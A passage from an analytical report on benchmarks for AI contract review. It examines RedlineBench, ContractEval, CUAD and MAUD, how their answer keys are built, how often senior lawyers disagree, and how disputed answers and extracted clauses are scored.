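The models made fewer and longer edits than the lawyers. In each paragraph they changed, lawyers made about three edits on average, averaging 101 characters each. The models made little more than one, with average lengths from 318 to 518 characters. About half of the lawyers' edits affected less than 30% of a paragraph, compared with 19% of GPT-5.5's and 38% of Claude Fable 5's. These figures come directly from the documents, without any judgment by a language model. Short edits are easier to check. If a lawyer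 inserts "except for fraud" into the liability cap, the reader sees three new words, but if the whole paragraph is replaced, both sides have to compare the old and new wording line by line. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score but the largest share of long edits, so a model can score well on the criteria overall and still have a fault that would annoy a supervising lawyer.

### How far the RedlineBench results reach

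RedlineBench covers one type of contract and three invented deals, all with the same vendor. Lawyers who negotiate loans or leases may have different priorities. The deals also lack the history of a real client relationship, although the playbook and brief provide far more specific detail than a fixed question does.

The benchmark's makers have a commercial interest in the results. Stanford CodeX's *Crosby*, an entry in a directory of legal technology companies, describes a service in which software agents and lawyers review and negotiate commercial contracts. Evidence that models still need experienced lawyers supports that business. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) reports that Crosby planned to fund two research fellows together with OpenAI, whose model came first. The planned funding does not mean that anyone favoured the model,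 and the makers published its poor result on edit length, but an independent repetition would still be useful.

It is also unclear how good a score of 50% is. Each lawyer based the criteria on their own redline, and another lawyer could have made different but equally acceptable choices. With the branching design, the makers could mark one lawyer's redline against another's criteria, but they have published no such scores. GPT-5.5 would look much stronger if experienced lawyers typically scored 60% on this test than if they scored 90%.

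Newer models may do much better. Crosby told Artificial Lawyer that it wanted to test Fable 5 again, but neither company appears to have published results for later models by early December 2026. The four scores are for models from the first half of the year, so they do not show whether current models still accept too many of the other side's changes.

### The case for narrow questions and the case for context

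Narrow questions are cheap to run. Liu and colleagues estimated that running GPT 4.1 on all of ContractEval would cost about $50, or just over one cent per question. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results from November on Harvey's broader benchmark, in which systems work through files to produce legal documents. The leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, cost $10.55 and took 29 minutes per task. Costs ranged from $0.06 to more than $25 per task depending on the model, so the comparison is rough. But a law firm can afford to repeat ContractEval whenever a supplier updates its software, and to run it on many more contracts.

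Clause-level benchmarks also make errors easier to diagnose. Liu and colleagues found that GPT 4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B scored close to zero on uncapped liability, although GPT 4.1 mini scored around 90% on governing law, so a developer would know to look at how the models handle uncapped liability. The cause is harder to identify when a model fails to limit an indemnity in a RedlineBench negotiation, because it may have missed the clause, misread the playbook or treated the point as too minor to contest.

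Complicated tasks also give the people who run a benchmark more chances to make mistakes. While running Harvey's benchmark, Vals AI found and fixed a fault in the software, which did not preserve tracked changes when it read submitted files, so the judges could not properly see inserted and deleted text. Harvey separately removed 17 criteria that no system could have met and replaced a source document that did not match its task. A fixed question has fewer parts that can fail unnoticed, though its answer key can still be wrong.

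In *TERMS-Bench*, AI systems bargain with a program that follows fixed rules, some of which involve chance, and anyone can reproduce a negotiation exactly from its starting settings. Each side has a price limit, a degree of urgency and a negotiating stance, and the scoring needs no human or AI judge. The trade-off is that the parties negotiate only the price of a single item, with no contract language to interpret and no way to exchange a higher cap for a narrower indemnity.

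The strongest evidence for adding context comes from outside law. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) studied questions such as "Is coffee good for you?", where a good answer depends on facts like whether the person has high blood pressure. People and language models chose between two answers, with and without such facts. Adding the facts raised agreement by roughly three to ten percentage points among the language models and three to five among people. It also made judgments based on style less common and, in some comparisons, changed which of two models came out ahead. The study used everyday questions and older models, and its human judges were not lawyers. Still, if two lawyers assess a liability cap with different clients in mind, they have an obvious reason to disagree, and naming the client would remove it.

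Narrow tests can also stop being informative. Vals AI's *CaseLaw* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian court cases, is now archived because scores had levelled off, even though the best was only 79.31%. Harder questions can postpone this problem, but making a liability cap harder to find still doesn't test whether a model can judge if a client should accept it.

A benchmark could test whether a system uses deal facts, and keep much of the efficiency of narrow questions, by changing one fact at a time. A system would receive the liability cap, the indemnity section and a short description of the client, and would recommend accepting or changing the cap. In the next question, only the client would change, from the game company to the store. If the recommendation should have changed but didn't, the developer would know which fact the system had failed to use. But these paired questions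 direct the system to the clause that matters, so they could not replace a test like the opening turn of RedlineBench, where the system has a whole contract and must choose which clauses are worth changing.

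## Who writes the answer key

Liu and colleagues took ContractEval's answer key from CUAD. They argue that its labels are accurate because CUAD's law students received 70 to 100 hours of specialised training. Training is a reason to expect accuracy, but it does not show how often the labels are right. The research project COHUBICOL says in its profile of the dataset, *Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD)*, that CUAD's makers do not specify how often experienced lawyers would make mistakes in the same task. Without that figure, nobody can say what score a system would need to beat an experienced lawyer.

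### One label's route into CUAD

Hendrycks and colleagues took CUAD's 510 contracts from EDGAR, the database in which companies file documents with the US securities regulator. Filed contracts are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than most, so the dataset has many examples of clauses that are otherwise hard to find. Companies also black out confidential details before filing, which leaves gaps in the answer key. The answer to a question about a date, for example, can be "1/[]/2020". A lawyer who found such a gap during due diligence would ask the seller for the full text.

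Before the labelling began, legal professionals chose the 41 categories. The Atticus Project's *Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD)*, the web page of the non-profit behind the dataset, describes them as important in corporate transactions such as mergers and acquisitions, so they suit the game company's sale. The project also wrote more than 100 pages of rules on how to recognise each category. The licence's assignment clause would then go through these steps:

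1. A student reads the licence in eBrevia, a contract review program, and labels the clause.
2. Students search for keywords to find clauses that they missed on the first reading.
3. Students export the labelled clauses into a report for each category and highlight any labels they consider wrong.
4. Experienced attorneys review the reports, answer the students' questions and, where necessary, discuss a label until everyone agrees.
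5. Attorneys and students go through the "extras", clauses that eBrevia's own AI assigns to a category but no person has labelled. They add the correct ones and repeat the exercise until nearly all the remaining extras are wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that three further annotators verified each label. They value the work at more than $2 million, assuming at least four readings of each of 9,283 pages at a lawyer's rate of $500 an hour. Students, however, did much of the reading.

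The labels for the engine licence clause depend more on the written definitions than on anyone's seniority. CUAD's anti-assignment category covers clauses that require consent or notice before a party assigns the contract. Its change-of-control definition lists "assignment by operation of law" as an example, so a student who follows it would probably label the clause under both categories. The change-of-control label would be correct under CUAD's definition but a false alarm in a share purchase, where such a clause generally does not apply.

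### Where senior judgment enters

| Decision | Who made it | Consequence for the game company's contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of clause matter | Legal professionals, once for all contracts | A non-compete clause is always worth finding, even if the buyer has no competing business |
| What belongs in each category | The project, in its written rules | A deadline for bringing claims counts as a cap on liability, even if the contract sets no maximum amount |
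| Which passages to label | Mostly law students | An oddly worded clause may escape notice |
| Whether a label is right | Experienced attorneys, with the students | The attorneys can correct a wrong label in a report |
| How much a clause matters to the client | Nobody | The engine licence and a minor hosting contract can get the same label |

The lawyers therefore judged importance by category rather than clause by clause. Hendrycks and colleagues call restrictive covenants, such as non-compete and exclusivity clauses, some of the most troublesome because they limit how a company can run its business. But an exclusivity clause in one of the game company's distribution agreements would trouble the technology company far more if it ran its own online game store. Even the most senior labellers could not have recorded this difference in the answer key, because they had no client to review the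 contracts for.

The attorneys' review was also better at catching wrong labels than missing ones, because the reports contained only clauses that somebody had already labelled. If the student, the keyword search and eBrevia all overlook a clause, the answer key lists none for that contract. If a system then finds the clause, its correct answer counts as a false positive. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, counted 2,938 test questions without a labelled answer, about 70% of the total. An older language model in that study returned text for 45% of them, and the scoring treated every such answer as an error.

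Most of those answers probably were errors, because Tekin had set the model to favour recall. But better models are more likely to find something the labellers missed, so gaps in the key do more harm as models improve. These gaps matter most in rare categories. For example, only one of the 102 test contracts has a labelled clause on source code escrow (the deposit of program code with a third party). If the labellers overlooked such a clause in one other contract, the number of contracts with a right answer would double.

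### How an inconsistent key penalises a correct answer

Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021) considered including CUAD in *LexGLUE*, a collection of seven legal language tests, but left it out. They first tried a simplified version, without unanswerable questions or very long answers, and the small language models of the time scored only about 10–20% on it. They then inspected the annotations by hand and concluded that they seemed to need revisiting.

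One of their objections was that CUAD mixes answers of a few words with answers as long as a paragraph, although the two seem to need different models and measures. The labels vary even within a category. For the parties to a contract, one label is "Imprimis Pharmaceuticals, Inc.", while another is "together, Blackwell and Munksgaard shall be referred to as 'the Publishers'". Others give only a role, such as "Franchisee", or a blank where the company removed the name.

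If a system answers the question about the publishers with "Blackwell and Munksgaard", a lawyer would have no complaint, but the answer scores poorly. All three words are in the label, so precision is 100%, but the label has 11 words, so recall is only 27%. F1, the measure that Chalkidis and colleagues used, is 43%. CUAD's matching rule makes an exception for parties and accepts an answer that contains the entire label. This helps a system that returns a sentence when the label is only a name, but it doesn't help here, because the label is the sentence. A system can protect its score by always returning the sentence, but this gives the senior lawyer more to read.

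The low scores could have other causes besides inconsistent labels. The models were weak by current standards, the measure was strict, and Chalkidis and colleagues also blame the limited number of training examples. They do not report how many labels are inconsistent. Senior lawyers also rarely need help identifying the parties.

Another of their examples is more worrying, although they use it only to illustrate a long answer. The passage labeled "termination for convenience" lets one party cancel if certain conditions are not met by the closing date. CUAD defines this category as a right to end the contract without cause, just by giving notice and waiting. The right in this passage depends on unmet conditions, so the label appears to be wrong under CUAD's own definition. A system that correctly left the passage out would lose credit.

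### MAUD and the outside lawyer

*MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023) puts more specialist judgment into its answer key. The dataset covers 152 agreements to buy US public companies and uses 92 multiple-choice questions from an American Bar Association study. The association had appointed a mergers lawyer to design them. Many concern the definition of a material adverse effect, which determines how badly the target's business must suffer before the buyer may withdraw. One asks whether the definition covers events that "would" or "could" reasonably be expected to have that effect. "Could" is easier for the buyer to satisfy. A clause label would show where the definition is but not which word it uses.

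The students had as much training as CUAD's, but they worked in teams of three and had to agree on each answer. An experienced mergers lawyer then reviewed every answer and referred questions to a panel of three to five expert lawyers when needed. Most answers therefore depended on a student team and one lawyer.

The researchers did not keep the records needed to calculate inter-annotator agreement, but the reviewing lawyers estimated that they agreed with the students about 80% of the time. This estimate gives some idea of what a specialist's review adds. Even if three trained students agreed with each other, the specialist would still dispute their work about one time in five.

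To check the finished key, a mergers lawyer who had not worked on the labelling answered the material adverse effect questions for ten randomly chosen agreements. The lawyer disagreed with 3 of 440 labels and, after conferring with the annotation team, decided that the key was better on all three.

MAUD's outside lawyer held the discussion with the people whose work was under examination, which makes the final result less independent. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study of label errors outside law, used a stricter procedure. Two experts labelled examples without seeing the original labels or a model's predictions, then discussed their disagreements with each other. Most of their changes came from recognising contradictions that one of them had missed, so discussion can improve labels.

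The difference hardly matters here, because even if the outside lawyer had been right all three times, the key would have been wrong on fewer than 1% of these answers. That is a good result for one of the hardest categories, although it comes from one lawyer and ten agreements. The check covered only the answers to the multiple-choice questions, not whether the students had found all the relevant text.

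### Harvey's changing key and Addleshaw Goddard's fixed one

Harvey, which sells legal AI tools, revises its answer key as it tests new systems. To make the key, hired transactional lawyers and Harvey's own review product first answer the same questions about a contract, according to *Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025). Each type of contract has between 22 and 37 questions, and there are more than 4,000 data points in all. Harvey's in-house legal researchers then settle the disagreements and check a sample of the answers on which the lawyers and the product agree. In later tests, the researchers sample answers that match the key and answers that differ from it, and reconsider doubtful ones.

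This procedure brings out distinctions that a clause label would hide. A model asked about the assignment of a lease might answer that the contract required both consent and notice, because a tenant has to give notice to obtain consent. The lawyers answered that it required consent, which de la Roche considers correct. CUAD's category covers consent or notice, so its labels do not separate the two answers. In other cases, a side letter (a short supplementary agreement) referred to terms in a main agreement that the reviewer did not have. Models sometimes guessed the terms, while the lawyers noted that the information was missing. With this kind of answer key, a reviewer can get credit for reporting missing information.

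Harvey has a stake in the outcome, and its employees decide who is right when its product disagrees with outside lawyers. De la Roche does not say whether these employees know which answer came from the product, or how often they have overturned the key. The article's main finding is that lawyers who used the product scored at least 5% higher than either the lawyers or the model alone. The design may favour that result, because these lawyers could compare their answers with the product's, much as the researchers did when they settled the key. A changing key also makes scores from different dates hard to compare unless Harvey re-marks the old answers.

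The law firm Addleshaw Goddard kept CUAD's labels but changed what counted as a correct answer. *The RAG Report* (Raini, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) describes tests for a due diligence platform the firm was building. An answer counted as correct if it returned at least 75% of the labelled text without inventing or misrepresenting anything. If a contract had no change-of-control clause, the firm did not penalise a system for returning a related one, such as an assignment clause. The firm wanted the relevant material to reach a later stage of the platform, which would assess the risks.

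A senior lawyer might well agree with that choice, since both kinds of clause can affect an acquisition. The choice also helps explain why average precision was at least 99% in all of the firm's own setups, so that nearly all the differences in score came from recall. Average F1 was 0.74 when GPT-4 Turbo received whole contracts and a single prompt. It rose to 0.95 in the best setup, which gave a different version of GPT-4 only selected excerpts, better instructions and a second prompt saying it had missed something. For caps on liability, recall rose from 17% to 90%.

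Some of the improvement came from explaining the categories. When asked for an agreement's effective date, the models often gave the date of the agreement instead, until Addleshaw Goddard added a sentence explaining the difference. The firm found this problem by comparing the models' answers with CUAD's labels, so its prompts may have taught the models some of the labellers' conventions as well as some law. The firm also has an interest in the results. It reports that its own system beat a commercial AI review tool, which scored 0.72, but it could not adjust that tool's internal settings and marked it against a requirement to quote clauses word for word.

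### How much correction changes the scores

Practising lawyers could measure the effect of CUAD's errors directly by correcting the labels and then marking the same answers again. *Overcoming Language Barriers* (2025), a study of the effects of Switzerland's new privacy law, reports a similar exercise on privacy policies. A legal expert reviewed cases where a model and the human annotators disagreed, and corrected a label only if the text clearly supported one reading. GPT-5's F1 scores on the original and corrected labels differed little. Reviewing only disagreements tends to favour the model, because the expert never sees the errors that the model shares with the annotators. The scores still changed little, so the expert probably found few clear errors.

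Correction can also leave many errors in place. For *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of US court decisions, a GPT model flagged sentences whose labels looked doubtful, and the researchers re-read them in context. They report that this reduced the number of mislabelled sentences by nearly one fifth, which, taken literally, means that more than four fifths remained.

Lawyers can avoid some of these problems by writing the test contracts themselves. Experienced lawyers did so for *ContractScrub*, a benchmark for the final check of a contract before signature, which covers errors such as the misuse of defined terms. A lawyer who plants an error knows where it is, but the answer key then contains only the kinds of error that the lawyer thought of, and real contracts may go wrong in other ways.

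### Seniority, written rules and later correction

Seniority seems to add most when a question requires interpretation. MAUD's specialists disagreed with about a fifth of the students' work, and another specialist then found almost nothing to change in the result. Seniority probably adds less to simple clause-finding. According to de la Roche, highly skilled lawyers made few consistent errors of judgment, and more often made slips such as confusing buyer and seller or overlooking an important phrase. A second reader can catch such slips without being more senior than the first.

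Written rules make it easy to apply a senior lawyer's decision to thousands of labels, even when the decision is strange. They also give the labellers an advantage over the models being tested. The students who labelled CUAD had more than 100 pages of rules, whereas the questions given to the models describe each category in a sentence or two. A benchmark that withholds the rules partly tests whether a model can guess them, which a senior lawyer would not expect a junior to do.

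A later review can reveal what the labellers missed if the reviewers look beyond disagreements. For CUAD, senior lawyers could read a random sample of the test contracts in full without seeing the labels, and publish separate counts of wrong and missing labels. Some differences from the labels would remain because competent lawyers can read the same clause differently. The rest would provide the first estimate of how many of a model's apparent errors are errors in the key.

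## When senior lawyers disagree about the right answer

An answer key normally has one right answer to each question. If two senior lawyers would answer differently, a system that gives one lawyer's answer loses credit whenever the key contains the other's. Some of these disagreements come from slips that a lawyer would admit to on a second look, while others are differences of judgment that would remain however careful both lawyers were. A senior lawyer can reasonably expect a junior to avoid slips, but not to share every judgment.

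### The senior lawyers in Better Call GPT

The legal software company Onit ran a test that shows how closely senior lawyers agree about contracts. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) had senior lawyers, junior lawyers, and legal process outsourcers (who do routine legal work for other companies) review ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand. Each contract came with a description of the parties and a playbook, and half of the reviews took the supplier's side and half the buyer's. For each standard in the playbook, the reviewers decided whether the contract met it and identified the passages that settled it. The majority view of the senior lawyers became the answer key for both tasks.

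| Reviewers | Agreement within the group (alpha) | F-score for deciding | F-score for locating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lawyers | 0.719 | – | – |
| Junior lawyers | 0.765 | 0.860 | 0.667 |
| Outsourced reviewers | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.770 |

The best models of the time, two versions of GPT-4, scored 0.871 for deciding and 0.740 for locating. Those scores are now out of date, but the human results are still useful. The juniors did much worse at locating, mainly because they found only 54% of the passages in the answer key. Of the passages they cited, 87% were correct.

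The agreement figures are harder to interpret. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing, measures how consistently a group's answers vary together from one question to the next. It rises with the number of raters, even if any two of them agree no more closely than before. For k raters whose answers have an average correlation of r, the standardised form is:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

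The alphas of 0.719 for seniors and 0.765 for juniors do not establish that seniors disagree more than juniors, because alpha depends partly on group size and Martin and colleagues do not state how many people each group had. If there were three seniors and five juniors, for example, the average correlation would be 0.46 between two seniors and 0.39 between two juniors, so the seniors would agree more closely with each other despite their lower alpha.

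The outsourced reviewers' alpha of 1 means they all gave the same answers. They may have checked each other's work before submitting it, which would fit the 201 minutes they spent on an average contract, compared with 43 for the seniors. They still scored only 0.874, so people can agree completely with each other and still differ from the key.

The table also lacks the most useful comparison, each senior lawyer's score against the majority of the seniors. The juniors' 0.860 would be a real shortfall if a typical senior scored 0.95, but if a typical senior scored 0.87, the juniors would be doing almost as well as the seniors who set the answer key.

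Two of the published examples show how strictly the senior lawyers read. In one, the standard required written consent for any publicity or use of the client's logo. The contract also required consent, but let one party show the other's name and logo in its customer lists. The senior lawyers decided that the contract did not meet the standard, while the AI model Claude 2.1 marked it as meeting the standard. This looks like a plain error by the model, because the exception is in the same clause.

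In the other example, the standard required immediate written notice of a data breach, and the contract required each party to "promptly notify" the other. The seniors rejected the clause because it did not require written notice. That is correct for the clause alone, but many contracts have a general section that requires all notices to be in writing. If this one did, another senior lawyer could reasonably have decided that the contract met that part of the standard.

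### Experience and the difficulty of the question

In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (Roegiest and McNulty, 2019), nine in-house legal professionals at Kira Systems reviewed 50 short contracts for five topics, including change of control, assignment and indemnities. Four of the nine had substantial due diligence experience. The study counted two reviewers as agreeing if the passages they marked overlapped at all. Experience made little difference to agreement. The average kappa was 0.77 between two highly experienced reviewers, 0.74 between two less experienced ones, and 0.76 between one of each.

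Roegiest and McNulty call their estimate optimistic because everyone worked for the same company, knew its definitions and received further instructions on what to mark. Lawyers from different firms would probably agree less. The lawyers who rated clauses for ACORD, for example, disagreed significantly on 21% of them.

The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of lawyers. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) studied French court decisions that apply an article of the Civil Code without naming it. Two of the researchers, both trained in French civil law, independently read 1,015 passages from decisions, each paired with an article, and judged whether the court had applied that article. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.33. One said yes to half of the pairs and the other to two thirds.

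These cases were deliberately hard, because the researchers had kept only pairs that a language model had classified as positive. The same two experts also read 100 pairs that the model had rejected, and agreed on 98 of them. A benchmark's agreement rate therefore partly reflects how many easy questions it contains. In contract review, most questions about governing law are presumably easy, so a high average could hide serious disagreement about liability.

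A third expert settled the 339 disputed pairs and rejected 92.6% of them. The final key has 450 positive pairs, fewer than either of the first two experts had marked (508 and 681). An article rarely counted as applied unless both of them had independently accepted it. A more permissive third expert could have produced a very different key from the same initial labels.

Floro and colleagues then tested whether models fail on the same cases that divide experts. Two thirds of the false positives of their best system, a combination of several models, fell on disputed pairs. A false positive can occur only on a pair labelled "no" in the key, and 56% of those pairs were disputed. The effect is therefore real, but smaller than a comparison with all pairs, only a third of which were disputed, would suggest. For two other models, the odds of a false positive were a little more than twice as high on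 disputed pairs labelled "no" as on undisputed ones.

### Why lawyers may not notice that others disagree

A benchmark's makers could ask the lawyer who writes the answer key to flag any question on which colleagues might differ. Experiments on contract interpretation suggest that the lawyer would miss many of these questions. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) gave each of 64 US judges one of two insurance disputes, chosen because courts had reached conflicting results in similar cases. In one dispute, workers fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and the employer's policy excluded injuries caused by "pollution". In the other, an explosion shook a neighbour's house, and the policy excluded damage from "earth movement". The judges decided whether the exclusion described what had happened, and estimated how many of 100 judges would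 agree with them.

| Dispute and answer | Judges who gave it | Agreement they expected, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution: yes | 12% | 70% |
| Pollution: no | 61% | 69% |
| Pollution: can't decide | 27% | 77% |
| Earth movement: yes | 23% | 71% |
| Earth movement: no | 71% | 73% |
| Earth movement: can't decide | 6% | 79% |

Judges expected about the same level of agreement whether they were in the majority or a small minority. Most were moderately or very confident in their answers. In a similar experiment, 120 members of the public split almost evenly on both disputes and also overestimated how many people shared their view.

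The study has limits as evidence about contract review because judges are not transactional lawyers, insurance policies differ from negotiated contracts, and the researchers chose disputes at the edge of a word's meaning. But a senior lawyer who writes an answer key also has to guess how others would read a clause. Solan and colleagues conclude that disagreement between judges is better evidence of ambiguity than any one judge's confidence. For a benchmark, this means collecting independent answers from several lawyers.

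### Telling errors from reasonable differences

A question can have a right answer even when people disagree about it. Grossman and Cormack (2012) showed this with a simple game in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*. Eleven volunteers, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, looked at 25 drawings of the letter T and had to pick out those that were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. Some pairs of players agreed on as few as 12% of the letters. Yet each letter's height and width differed by more than 5%, so a ruler would have settled every case. Measured against the right answers, accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

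For legal documents, the closest thing to an exact measurement is a careful second reading against written rules. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public tests of search systems, tried this on a large scale. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes a mock lawsuit in which eleven teams searched the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron for documents that the company would have to hand over. For each of seven requests, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority had the final say on which documents were relevant. In most cases, a team could consult this lawyer for up to ten hours.

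Law students, other volunteers and professional reviewers first labelled a sample of the documents, using guidelines based on the Topic Authority's advice. The teams could then appeal to the Topic Authority against any label they considered wrong. They appealed against 2,976 of the 49,285 labels and won 89% of the appeals.

Grossman and Cormack re-read a sample of the documents whose labels the Topic Authorities had overturned. They judged the Topic Authority clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%. The remaining 5% or so were arguable, meaning that informed, reasonable people could differ. The researchers had expected most of the documents to be borderline. Neither was independent of the exercise, since Grossman had been one of the Topic Authorities and Cormack had taken part in the 2009 tests.

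Most of these disagreements were between a senior lawyer and a less experienced reviewer, so they do not show how often two senior lawyers would differ. In a small follow-up that comes closer to this comparison, Grossman re-reviewed ten documents without seeing the earlier labels. Cormack had disagreed with her original ruling on each document or found the point arguable. She repeated her ruling on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. The documents were unusually contentious, so this is not her general error rate, but it shows that a senior lawyer's answer key can change if the same lawyer answers the questions twice.

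Grossman and Cormack describe the teams' scores before and after the appeals as dramatically different. Teams that appealed more of the labels they disagreed with also closed more of the gap to a perfect score (a correlation of 0.86). Hedin and colleagues point out that the appeals may not be the only cause, since a team that understood the Topic Authority well would both search better and choose better appeals. On one request, neither team appealed much, and the researchers considered the scores for that request unreliable.

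The procedure is biased because it corrects a label only if a competitor objects. If a contract benchmark let companies appeal against its answer key, those with the most lawyers available would probably find the most errors whose correction would benefit them.

### The highest score a system can expect

Disagreement between lawyers limits how well even an ideal system can score. Suppose that two senior lawyers agree on 80% of yes/no questions about contracts. The figure is an assumption, because none of the studies above reports raw agreement between two senior lawyers on such questions. Suppose also that each question has a consensus answer, the one most senior lawyers would give, and that each lawyer departs from it with the same probability, e, independently of the other. The two agree when both give the consensus answer or both depart from it:

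(1 − e)² + e² = 0.80, so e ≈ 0.11

Each lawyer therefore departs from the consensus on about 11% of questions. If one of them writes the answer key, a system that always gives the consensus answer scores about 89%. It loses the other 11% because the key is wrong or unusual.

A key based on the majority of three lawyers is better, because it departs from the consensus only if at least two of them do:

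3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 0.04

The same system would then score about 96%. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of agreement.

| Two lawyers agree on | Each departs from the consensus on | Highest expected score, one lawyer's key | Highest expected score, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of questions | 5% | 95% | 99% |
| 80% of questions | 11% | 89% | 96% |
| Two thirds of questions | 21% | 79% | 88% |

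If senior lawyers agree with each other 80% of the time, one would score only 80% against another's answer key, and about 86% against the majority answer of three others. A system that scored 88% against that majority would have beaten a typical senior lawyer at matching the consensus, even though its score might look mediocre.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that lawyers depart from the consensus independently and equally often on every question. Suppose instead that all senior lawyers agree on 60% of questions and are evenly divided on the other 40%, where each lawyer's answer is effectively a coin toss. Two of them would again agree on 80% of questions, because they would match on half of the coin tosses. But those questions would have no consensus answer, so no system could expect to score above 80%, however many lawyers voted on the answer key.

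Real disagreement probably lies between these extremes. The French experts agreed on 98% of the easy pairs and two thirds of the hard ones, so their disagreements were not spread evenly. Adding readers will improve the answer key if most disagreements are slips, as in the TREC sample, but will mainly show how evenly the profession is divided if most are reasonable differences. Three lawyers trained at the same firm may also misread a clause in the same way, in which case a majority vote would confirm the error.

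Search engine researchers have estimated how far disagreement between human labellers limits what a benchmark can measure. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new people relabel a popular test from 2019. The new labels often differed from the old ones but produced much the same ranking of systems (a correlation of about 0.90), although some systems dropped considerably. The researchers then scored the human labellers as if they were search engines and concluded that about 0.81 out of 1 was a reasonable upper limit. The leading systems had already reached 0.78 to 0.80. A score above the limit might mean only that a system had learned the original labellers' habits.

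A law firm should be cautious about small differences near the top of a contract benchmark. If one lawyer wrote the answer key and the limit is around 89%, a system that scores 91% may be better than one that scores 88% at predicting that lawyer's answers, but no better at reading contracts.

### Ways to score a disputed question

Suppose three of five senior lawyers say the game company's engine licence requires the licensor's consent for a planned merger, and two say it doesn't. A benchmark could score this question in at least four ways.

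| Method | Credit for "yes" | Credit for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 |
| Adjudication by another senior lawyer | 1 or 0, depending on the ruling | The reverse |
| Several accepted answers | 1 | 1 |
| Credit in proportion to the votes | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Majority vote is simple and removes many individual mistakes, but it treats a three-to-two vote the same as a five-to-none vote. A proposal for the courts offers a partial solution. In *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017) suggest settling disputes over a contract's meaning by surveying the public and choosing the majority's reading. In a later article, *Interpreting a Contract*, they and their colleagues add that a term should count as ambiguous if no reading wins clearly. A benchmark could likewise require four votes out of five and label everything else as disputed.

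Adjudication works well when a disagreement comes from an error, because the adjudicator can return to the text and the written rules. It also resembles practice, where one senior lawyer takes responsibility for the final advice. But when the question is arguable, adjudication replaces a division of opinion with one person's preference. The answer key should then at least record the dispute and each side's reasons, so that a law firm that reads such clauses differently can rescore the answers.

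Accepting several answers is fairer to a system that takes a reasonable minority view. But if a benchmark accepts both answers to a yes/no question, every system gets full marks, including one that guesses. Accepting several answers is more useful when the answers include reasons. A benchmark could accept "yes, because the clause covers any transfer by operation of law" and "no, because the licensee survives the merger", but reject either conclusion if its reason misstates the contract or the deal.

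Scores can reflect consensus in two ways. The benchmark can give each answer credit in proportion to its votes, as in the table, or give the whole question less weight when lawyers are divided. The consensus scores that micro1 calculated for RedlineBench could support either approach. Proportional credit makes the score less dependent on one vote, but it rewards a system for agreeing with the majority even if the minority has noticed something the others missed. If divided questions get less weight, the benchmark may mostly measure performance on clauses of little concern, because lawyers may well be most divided over the clauses that could stop the deal.

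None of these methods alone distinguishes a slip from a difference of judgment. The lawyers can usually make that distinction themselves if they first answer alone and then exchange reasons. A lawyer who overlooked the words "by operation of law", for example, will usually change the answer on seeing them quoted. If both lawyers have read the same words, know the same facts and still disagree, the question should be classed separately as arguable. The benchmark can then report one figure for settled questions and another for how often a system recognises an arguable point and gives the main reason on each side.

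This need not be too expensive. If three senior lawyers each spent 43 minutes per contract, as Onit's did, they could review ContractEval's 102 test contracts in about 220 hours in total. That would cost around $110,000 at the $500 an hour that Hendrycks and colleagues assumed for CUAD. The cost could be higher, since many of the contracts are long and each comes with 41 questions.

Changing the question can also remove some disagreements. The five lawyers who are divided over whether the licence requires consent may all recommend asking for it, because a short letter to the licensor is easy to send and the game company cannot sell its games without the engine. They would split three to two on a benchmark question about the legal effect of the clause, but they might all agree if they were also asked what the buyer should do before closing.

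## Scoring extracted clauses against the answer key

Even when senior lawyers agree on which passage answers a question, a system may quote slightly too little of it or far too much, so a benchmark needs a rule for how closely the quoted text must match the passage. ContractEval and CUAD use the same contracts, questions and labels but different scoring rules, so an answer can pass under one and fail under the other.

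### How ContractEval marks an answer

Liu and colleagues tested 19 systems dating from around mid-2025. Four were proprietary models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The other 15 were open models, which a law firm can run on its own computers without sending client documents elsewhere. Ten of the 15 were variants of Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with a step-by-step "thinking" mode on or off and in some cases compressed to save memory.

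Each answer falls into one of four classes:

| Answer key | System's answer | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled passage | Text that covers the whole passage | True positive (TP) |
| A labelled passage | Text that omits any of it, or "no related clause" | False negative (FN) |
| Empty | Any text | False positive (FP) |
| Empty | "No related clause" | True negative (TN) |

Precision is P = TP / (TP + FP) and recall is R = TP / (TP + FN). Two scores blend them:

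F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R) = 5TP / (5TP + FP + 4FN)

F1 weights a miss and a false alarm equally, while F2 weights a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm. Precision has a narrower meaning here than usual. If a system quotes the wrong clause from a contract that also contains the right one, the error lowers recall but not precision, even though the lawyer has to read irrelevant text.

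The benchmark also measures Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words that the answer and the label share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

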